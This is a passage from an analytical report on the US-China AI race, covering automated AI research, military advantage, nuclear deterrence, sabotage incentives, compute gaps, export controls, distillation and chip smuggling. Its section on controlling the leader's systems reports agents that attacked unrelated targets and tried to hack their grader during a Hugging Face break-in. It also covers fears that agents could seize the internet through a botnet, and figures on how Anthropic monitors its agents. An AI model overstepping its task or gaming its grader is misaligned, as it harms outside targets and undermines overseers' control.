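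### Models that do AI research

An AI researcher thinks of a change to a model or its training, writes the code, tests it on a small scale, reads the results and decides what to try next. A model that could do all this could work on its own successor. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, models build their successors without people.

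The process could speed up or slow down, depending on how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to double the efficiency of its software, and each doubling lets it do twice as much automated research on the same chips. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes three times as much, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven. Twice as many automated researchers also won't get twice as much done if they have to queue for the same processors to run their experiments.

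In September 2026, Anthropic described its progress towards automation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how much of each task AI had taken over. The share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February to about 26 percent by August. In the work it led, Claude did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

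These numbers are uncertain because an AI company had its own model grade how much that model contributes. The increase from February to August is harder to dismiss, unless the grading also changed. But the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up the whole laboratory. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Larger gains would have to come from the work that people and models share, or from experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run.

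The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which matches an 80 percent share on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same method converts METR's range to about 1.2 to 2.4.

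On those figures, the acceleration was five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

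The same group's forecasts have changed considerably. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. The large revision in November followed a single estimate of the pace at one company, and that estimate had a wide range. There is also evidence that people remain a bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a study, covered by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up.

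AI research is therefore already partly automated, and it is probably moving faster as a result. Full automation is still a forecast, but it now looks much closer than it did in the summer.

### How a lead grows and how it leaks

Automated research can make a lead more valuable without making it longer. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models begin to speed up its research by a factor of 1.7, and the rival gets the same boost when it reaches the same point six months later. After a year, the leader has made progress that would have taken 20.4 months at the old pace, and the rival has made 16.2 months' worth. Measured this way, the gap has grown from 6 months to 10.2. The rival still needs six months to reach the leader's present position, because its research has sped up too. If both were working at ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal progress that once took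 five years.

The lead also gets longer if the rival is short of chips. Suppose the rival's smaller stock of chips limits its own later speed-up to 1.3. After a year it is behind by 12.6 months of progress at the old rate, and would need almost ten months to reach where the leader is then. This is the main reason believers in transformative AI care so much about compute. Chips give the leader a better model now and let it run more automated researchers later.

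Theft could cancel the American head start. Aschenbrenner thinks China could easily steal from American laboratories unless they greatly improved their security, and that somebody could explain the most important discoveries in a one-hour call. He also thinks China could put those discoveries to use, since its engineers already train large models well. Or China might steal the weights of an automated researcher and run it immediately. It would run fewer copies because it has fewer chips, but it might still overtake the United States if it were willing to take more risks.

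If the leading company keeps its best model to itself, rivals can copy less of it by distillation. Anthropic did this for a time with Mythos Preview, and a company whose model was valuable mainly for doing research would have a stronger reason to do so. But the company would give up sales, and its country's armed forces couldn't use the model unless the company gave them access. The leader would have to restrict access enough to stop rivals from copying its models while still sharing them widely enough to benefit from them.

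### From research to military power

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the military effect is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and fought from prepared positions. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. By his figures, 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He attributes the result to a technical lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft.

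At ten times the ordinary pace, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of progress. At 1.7 times the ordinary pace, a nine-month lead would be worth about 15 months, which would be unlikely to decide a war. The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War therefore holds only if weapons development accelerates enormously along with AI research. A lead in superintelligence would also start in a data centre, whereas the coalition's lead was in fielded forces. The coalition had built its equipment in quantity, trained with it for years and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began.

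In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, list a sudden "wonder weapon" as one of the five. Their example is a cyber capability that would let its owner strike first and leave the enemy unable to respond in kind. But they think technical breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons, and like Horowitz they put more weight on adopting a technology than on inventing it first.

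A better model could have its quickest effect in cyber operations, and American officials appear to agree. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that they were testing whether Anthropic's Mythos, one of the best models in the world, could hack into highly protected foreign networks. Senior National Security Agency officials also argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. But the government hadn't settled who could use Anthropic's products. The Air Force told large contractors to remove them from weapons and control software by 1 September, then within a month told the contractors to disregard the order for now.

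The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this kind of delay is the rule. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products adopted, and they expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity. People have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because a system that does well in tests may be too unreliable to use, and some of what it has to learn comes only from experience in the real world. They also doubt that greater intelligence translates into power as directly as the argument assumes. For example, they expect AI to do little better than trained people at predicting political events, because much of what decides those events is random or unknown to anyone.

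Evidence on automated research suggests that AI is now speeding up improvements in AI methods, which weakens this view's claims about invention. The evidence weakens its claims about adoption much less, because drones still need testing, crews and factories. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, partly because much of it is secret. A government that feared defeat might accept risks that a hospital or a bank would not, as both sides in Ukraine have done with drones.

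Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome the shortage of factories by solving robotics, after which robots would build more robot factories. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leader's economy would far exceed its rival's. The size of the gap depends on how long the rival goes without the same technology. If the leader grew at 30 percent a year for ten years and the rival at 5 percent, the ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's would increase more than eightfold. If the rival got the technology after two years and then grew equally fast, the ratio would increase by only 53 percent.

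A gain of that size would matter in a long war, but a large industrial base could offset it. If robot factories can double their output every six months, a leader with a six-month head start would produce twice as much as a rival that began with the same capacity, but only as much as a rival that began with twice the capacity. China's factories could therefore offset a lead of several months, as Amodei's fear of Chinese parity implies. Bauschard objects more broadly that people who treat the best model as the measure of national power overlook minerals, energy, engineers and logistics.

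Aschenbrenner names many advantages of reaching transformative AI first. He even thinks superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is therefore unfair to him when it says that believers in the race don't specify what those advantages are.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed country deters attack because some of its weapons would survive and could be used to strike back. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. He imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging an enemy's nuclear forces from inside its territory, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If he is right, a lead in AI could be decisive against China or Russia. Otherwise, a much weaker country could still deter the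 leader from destroying it, although the leader might win a limited war.

In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined whether AI could help an attacker locate and destroy nuclear forces, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They concluded that even very powerful AI would struggle to give an attacker enough confidence to attack, because of physical limits and the defender's countermeasures.

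Submarines illustrate the physical limits. Light and radio travel poorly through seawater, so navies mostly search by sound, and a modern submarine is hardly louder than the sea around it. Better software could pick out fainter sounds from the noise. In open water, sound weakens by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, at least fairly close to the source, so software that detects a sound 6 decibels fainter doubles a sensor's range. If each sensor can hear a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering a million square kilometres takes about 3,200 sensors. Doubling the range cuts that to about 800, but the searcher still has to put them in the sea and keep the other side from removing them. A submarine 6 decibels quieter would bring the number back to 3,200.

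Mobile launchers raise a similar difficulty on land. Half an hour after a satellite photographs it, a launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres. That is an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres, though roads narrow the search. AI can search the next photograph in seconds, but the attacker needs more satellites or drones to get that photograph sooner.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are less confident that nuclear forces can stay hidden. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argued that computing had already made nuclear weapons more accurate and their targets easier to find, so countries could no longer assume their arsenals would survive. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argued that AI can also help the side that hides, because a defender can use it to design decoys and false signals that mislead the attacker's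 algorithms.

The attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and each escapes or survives independently of the others. The chances look like this:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In reality, the launchers' chances of survival would be correlated. A decoy that fooled the attacker's software once would probably fool it many times, and the attacker could not rehearse against the real forces. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many launchers at once, but the attacker would learn whether it had worked only after starting a nuclear war.

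Missile defence could make up for some failures. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a warhead, firing two at each of 20 incoming warheads gives a 44 percent chance of stopping them all, and firing four gives 97 percent. Aschenbrenner is right that interceptors in huge numbers could make a difference. But these figures again depend on failures being independent, and a good decoy could draw off all four shots. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of some 300 weapons. Many of those were slow drones, and if the 1 percent that got through had carried nuclear warheads, there would have been about three nuclear explosions.

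Better software alone looks unlikely to disarm a major nuclear power. Software that could also design and build millions of sensors, drones and interceptors would be much more dangerous. The country ahead in AI would take years to build them unless AI transformed production first, and its rival could use that time to build more missiles, hide them better or arrange to launch them at the first warning of an attack.

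### The time needed to use a lead

A lead in fielded forces is decisive only if it lasts longer than the leader needs to exploit it. That lead depends on how long each side takes to field systems, as well as on the model lead. Suppose the United States fields a drone that China can't stop, and China can field a counter nine months later. If American factories need six months to build enough drones for a campaign and the campaign takes two months, the lead is just long enough. If the factories need a year, China will have its counter before the campaign begins. In cyber operations, the leader might need only hours to exploit a lead.

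Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the atomic bomb. The bomb's history shows how a large lead can go unused. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. America had few bombs at first, its leaders did not want to start another war, and nobody was sure the bombs would defeat the Soviet army.

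A leader in AI would also have to decide how to use its advantage. It could attack, or threaten to attack and demand concessions. A threat works only if the rival believes the new capability exists, but demonstrating it may show the rival how to counter it. Aschenbrenner would prefer a deal. He writes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. That plan depends on China believing both that it has lost and that the United States will keep its word.

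### Sabotage and first strikes

A rival that believed the argument would have good reason to act before the leader was ready. Aschenbrenner himself expects a "big incentive" to disable the enemy's superintelligence clusters before they can produce an unbeatable missile defence or drone force. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development. He writes that a large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act.

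Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this incentive. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could strike first and survive. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they would probably threaten or carry out sabotage, for example by cyberattack. The threat alone might stop the project.

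The threat of sabotage is a less reliable deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists the main objections from research groups, including RAND: rivals may not be able to see how far a project has got, nobody has agreed which step would justify sabotage, and an attack could escalate. A training run that produces a dangerous model may look like any other from outside, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. A cyberattack might also delay a project by only a few weeks, and the owner could copy the model's weights to another site. Bombing the data centres would do more lasting damage, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

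Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect states to threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone approves, so they think it is better to agree on measures that keep the situation stable. This reasonably describes what a frightened government might do, but it gives less reason to expect that the sabotage would work.

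The incentive also depends on what the rival believes. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, the researcher Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy and public services rather than build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board. A government with that outlook might not try to stop an American project in time. It might also change its mind quickly, and public American claims that the winner will dominate the world could prompt it to do so. Beall (2025) told Congress that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and suggested exploring a narrow agreement with China if each side could verify it.

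### Control of the leader's own systems

All five premises assume that the AI does what its owner wants. A country whose models pursued other goals would not have a decisive advantage, however capable they were, and might be the first to suffer from them. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly address this case. Bauschard accuses Amodei of forgetting it when discussing China, because he warns in the same essay that AI may escape human control but assumes that it would obey the Chinese state. The criticism is partly unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes also predicts that Chinese projects would have control problems, and warns of military dominance "even if they avoid those risks".

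The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the evidence that swayed Amodei. He wrote that a large group of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet by assembling a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His fear is a forecast, and the break-in itself did little damage. But if a military relied on such agents, they could launch an attack it had not ordered.

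Companies do monitor their agents. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in a month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the roughly 50 most serious. These figures don't measure how much the company misses, and a model that did most of the research on its successor would have many chances to pass on a fault.

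A longer lead gives the leader time to look for such faults. Aschenbrenner imagines using six months of it for safety work at a critical point, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. Amodei told ChinaTalk, an interview series, that if the two countries were level, almost nothing would stop either from pressing ahead. Both men therefore want a large American lead partly so that America can slow down. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his forecasts have fared, finds that his plan depends on AI remaining controllable, and that later research on deceptive behaviour in models has weakened the grounds for his optimism.

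Slowing down would quickly use up the American lead. According to Parekh (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Under such a law, three generations of models would involve six to nine months of waiting, while The Cipher Brief cited estimates that the American lead is three to seven months. People and older models would keep working during each wait, so the United States would lose less time than that. Even so, it could not wait many times without losing its lead, unless China also waited or had too few chips to catch up.

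## Where denying chips has an effect and where it does not

A chip shortage that stops China from training a frontier model may not affect its ability to train the vehicle recogniser that guides a drone at all, because the largest known training run for a frontier model took nearly 200 million times as much compute as training the recogniser.

### Five uses of compute

A recogniser running on a weapon needs only about 0.3 trillion operations per second, far below the export thresholds. Every drone needs its own chip, so an army buys huge numbers of them, but they are ordinary commercial parts with ready substitutes. Selling an American chip to the PLA can still break the separate rules on military users, but Russia's experience suggests that such rules are hard to enforce for parts this common. If supplies did stop, the army would be affected only once its stock ran out, and would then have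 to redesign the guidance around a weaker board.

Training the recogniser takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed would finish in a little over two hours, and a chip half as fast would take less than five. The simulated swarm of twenty drones would need eight H100s for about a week. Gaming cards, older data-centre chips and Huawei's processors can all do this work, so a PLA laboratory that could buy no more American chips might see little effect for years. A shortage would delay only the large weapons simulations, and it would do so as soon as the existing supercomputers were fully booked.

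Running a large language model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token. If 10,000 staff officers each used a million tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters, they would need 2 × 10^21 operations a day. Chips usually run far below their peak speed when generating text because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of peak speed, doing all the work in an eight-hour day would take about 700 H100s. Running 100,000 AI agents, each producing 50 tokens a second around the clock, would take about 10,000 H100s.

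Weaker chips can do this job because an operator can spread the users over many separate servers. The operator then either uses more electricity and accepts slower responses, or runs a smaller model. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that in a war the number and speed of the copies each side could run would matter as well as the quality of the model. A ban on sales takes years to reduce the number of copies because installed chips keep working, but the owner of rented chips can cut off access at once. A government can also give its military priority, so a shortage would probably affect civilian users before the PLA.

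Frontier training needs so many chips that they become hard to assemble. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That would occupy some 195,000 H100s for ninety days at a third of their peak speed. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast links, and a faulty one can hold up the others. A developer can use a larger number of weaker chips, or find methods that need less compute. In Epoch's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023, and it scored 145 on Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. After a ban on new sales, a developer can still repeat last year's run on the chips it has, but it falls behind over the next year or two as its competitors' runs outgrow its cluster.

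Before a frontier run, researchers test changes to the model and its training at a smaller scale. A thousand experiments at a thousandth of the final size use as much compute as the final run. Training agents takes additional compute. As Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, developers have agents attempt tasks repeatedly in real or simulated software environments, so savings in the first stage of training don't remove the need for chips.

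According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $840 million, less than a tenth of that. The rest has to cover experiments, service to customers and any larger training runs. A laboratory short of chips slows down within weeks, because its researchers have to queue for them, but outsiders see the effect only when the next model is late or disappointing. Published research is the best substitute for chips, because it lets a laboratory that is behind avoid many failed experiments.

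| Use | Rough amount of compute | Does it require controlled chips? | Substitutes | When denial hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on a weapon | 0.3 trillion operations per second for each drone | No | Hobby boards, Chinese edge chips | When stocks run out, and then only a little |
| Training a narrow system | 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP | No | Gaming cards, older chips, Huawei chips | Hardly ever, except for large simulations |
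| Running large models for many users | 700 H100s for 10,000 officers, 10,000 for 100,000 agents | No, but weaker chips cost more to run | Smaller models, Huawei chips, fewer users | At once for rented chips, over years for owned ones |
| Training a frontier model | 5 × 10^26 FLOP or more | Largely, at present | More chips of a weaker kind, better methods | Over one or two years |
| Experiments for the next model | Possibly as much as the final run, or more | Largely, at present | Published research, distillation | Within weeks in the laboratory, later for outsiders |

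### How large the compute gap could become

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimated how American policy could change the compute gap. In their transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips remotely through the big American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Goujon and Reynolds think either policy makes sense only if Washington also closes the smuggling routes and ends unregulated rentals.

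Under the transactional policy, the American advantage peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Strict enforcement doubles the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio rises to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, or falls to 5 if production grows fast. The 6 seems to be the starting ratio under strict enforcement, so the fair comparison between the two policies in 2027 is 12 against 7.

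If the American total is the same in every case, the ratios for 2030 imply that China would have about 6 percent as much compute as the United States with strict controls and weak Chinese production. It would have 20 percent with either a looser American policy or strong production, and 33 percent with both. Each change adds 13 or 14 percentage points, so by 2030 Chinese production would affect China's relative compute about as much as American policy would. Goujon and Reynolds expect Washington to settle between the two policies, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

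The ratio compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. It leaves out American companies' data centres abroad, and it might count chips that Chinese companies rent in America on both sides.

The gap is much larger when counting only the compute each country adds in one year, rather than the total it has accumulated, as Rhodium Group does. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. The ratio would fall below 4 if Nvidia could sell China its B30A chip. If other American companies could sell comparable chips too, China would obtain slightly more compute than the United States in the most generous case.

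National totals may also be the wrong comparison. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argued that China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the Americans. He projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, most of them weaker. China's total included 1.9 million H20 and B20 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and 1.9 million Huawei chips, but no smuggled or rented ones. He based the projections on expected deliveries, and Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, so China's actual total may have been quite different. Even half of 4.6 million chips would have been enough for more than twenty clusters of 100,000, the size of the largest American training clusters at the time.

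Concentration can shrink the gap that matters for a single model. Suppose the United States has twelve times as much compute as China, and its leading laboratory uses a tenth of the American total. If China gives four-tenths of its own compute to one laboratory, that laboratory has a third as much as its American rival:

12 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 3.

The other Chinese companies would then have to share the remaining chips, and the chosen laboratory might waste its chips on a bad idea that a competitor would have avoided. American companies can also concentrate their compute. Epoch AI found that the leading frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so they could still take a larger share. Harithas himself thought China's approach would stop working in the long run, because by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions of chips.

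### From a compute gap to a delay

If the compute behind both sides' largest training runs grows g-fold a year, a rival with R times less compute can match today's leading run after

delay in years = log R ÷ log g.

If frontier training compute grows by a factor of g = 4.5 a year, a rival with a third of the leader's compute is about 9 months behind, and one with a twelfth is about 20 months behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent range of four to six. With g = 5, the delays shorten to about 8 and 19 months.

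Growth in training compute could slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Frontier developers have increased their training compute faster than that partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and they can't do that indefinitely. If training compute also grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same compute gap would produce a much longer delay.

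The formula also equates compute with capability. Amodei guessed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of four each year. If a rival gets those methods at the same time as the leader, its capability grows by a factor of 5 × 4 = 20 a year, and the delay is much shorter.

| Compute gap (R) | Delay if g = 2.5 | Delay if g = 5 | Delay if g = 20, with better methods |
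|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 21 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7 | 25 months | 15 months | 8 months |
| 12 | 33 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 17 | 37 months | 21 months | 11 months |

Even the last column assumes that R stays constant, that both sides are equally skilled, and that each uses the same share of its chips for training. It leaves out distillation, which shortens the delay, and any speedup the leader gets from automating its own research, which lengthens it.

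A larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, though it calls both compute figures speculative. Grok 4 scored 147 on the capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks on one scale, adjusting for how hard each one is. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The data run to about the end of 2025. By then, GPT-5 had taken roughly sixteen times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which implies a delay of about 20 months if g = 5 and 11 months if g = 20. The average measured gap is shorter than both, so Chinese developers were either getting more out of their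 chips than the formula implies or getting help from elsewhere.

These measurements show how long ago an American model reached the score that a Chinese model has now. By this measure, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind in July 2026, using preliminary scores. A defence planner would rather know how long China will take to reach the present American level, which can be longer if American progress has sped up. The same analysis estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview 8.6 months after that model's release and Zhipu 8.8 months after. These two estimates extend past trends and depend on an indirect estimate of how good Mythos Preview was.

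Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. A small difference in scores can mean a long delay, especially on an easy test. A model that scores 97 out of 100 makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 94, and the developer of the weaker model may need many months to catch up.

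The gap also varies with the task. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2 percent in the British and American governments' cyber test, more than twice Kimi K3's score. By October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model for cyber operations, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models.

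The newest results suggest that the United States has pulled further ahead of China. In early December 2026, according to Qi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before the firm switched to harder tests of software engineering, science and reasoning in late October. The change of tests explains part of the fall, though the old tests may have missed a real weakness in long, difficult work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. For most purposes, a reasonable estimate of the gap at the end of 2026 is four to nine months, and the upper end is more likely for work that a model must do on its own.

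### Open weights and distillation

Some of what the controls are meant to deny reaches China or the PLA by other routes. Open-weight models get past the controls most easily, because anyone can copy the files. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one in July. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average since January.

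Open-weight models help the PLA directly. It has already asked suppliers for tools built on DeepSeek and others, and it can run these models on its own machines without telling the developer. Chip controls can't withdraw a model that is already public. They might delay or weaken the next Chinese model, and they might limit how many copies of a very large model the PLA can run.

Distillation transfers capability without moving any chips. Qi writes that the most valuable material for coding agents is the full record of how the stronger model explored the code, ran tests and corrected its mistakes. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had linked about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to teams at DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. It described a larger campaign in September. The companies haven't publicly confirmed all the details, and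 nobody outside them knows how much distillation improved their models.

A rough calculation shows why distillation is attractive to a developer short of chips. The usual rule of thumb for training a language model is six operations per active parameter per token. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, training a model with 30 billion active parameters on all of them would take

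6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

That is about three days' work for 64 H100s. The developer would still need a decent base model, and that model would learn less than the total suggests if the exchanges repeated a few problems many times. PLA researchers have themselves trained small models on the outputs of American ones, so distillation helps the PLA directly as well as through Chinese companies. Chip controls do little to stop distillation. To stop it, American companies have to detect the accounts used for it and hide more of their models' reasoning.

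If American companies succeed, the delay could grow even if the number of chips stayed the same. A Chinese developer that no longer got the leader's methods quickly would move from the last column of the table towards the middle one. With a compute gap of 5, its delay would rise from 6 months towards 12.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling range from millions of dollars to billions because investigators count different things. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips from April to July 2025, and an American indictment that accuses employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch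 Brief*, writes that trade data suggest $3 billion went through Malaysia.

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip accounts for 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

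Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on a mismatch in customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so a Taiwanese server that stops in Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The mismatch includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of these servers in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. They believe even more go through the United States, but the public trade figures they present don't establish that.

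Smuggling gives the PLA its most direct access to the best hardware. C4ADS examined contracts that hid restricted chips inside larger purchases and found that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A few dozen chips are enough to run a capable model or train a narrow one, and border inspections will not catch every server. Stopping the large shipments would slow Chinese frontier developers more than it would slow the PLA. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

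### Rented data centres abroad

A Chinese company doesn't have to import a chip to use it. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. A finished model fits on a few drives, so blocking chip shipments to China doesn't keep out models built on those chips elsewhere.

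Renting chips abroad was often legal, and by 2026 it had become a large business. Parekh cites the *Wall Street Journal* on giant data centres in Malaysia that supplied China's leading AI companies. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), relaying the *South China Morning Post* in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, put the compute China rents abroad at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If one developer could use a million H100s together, at a third of their peak speed, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about seventeen days. In practice, the rented chips are spread across different sites and shared by many customers.

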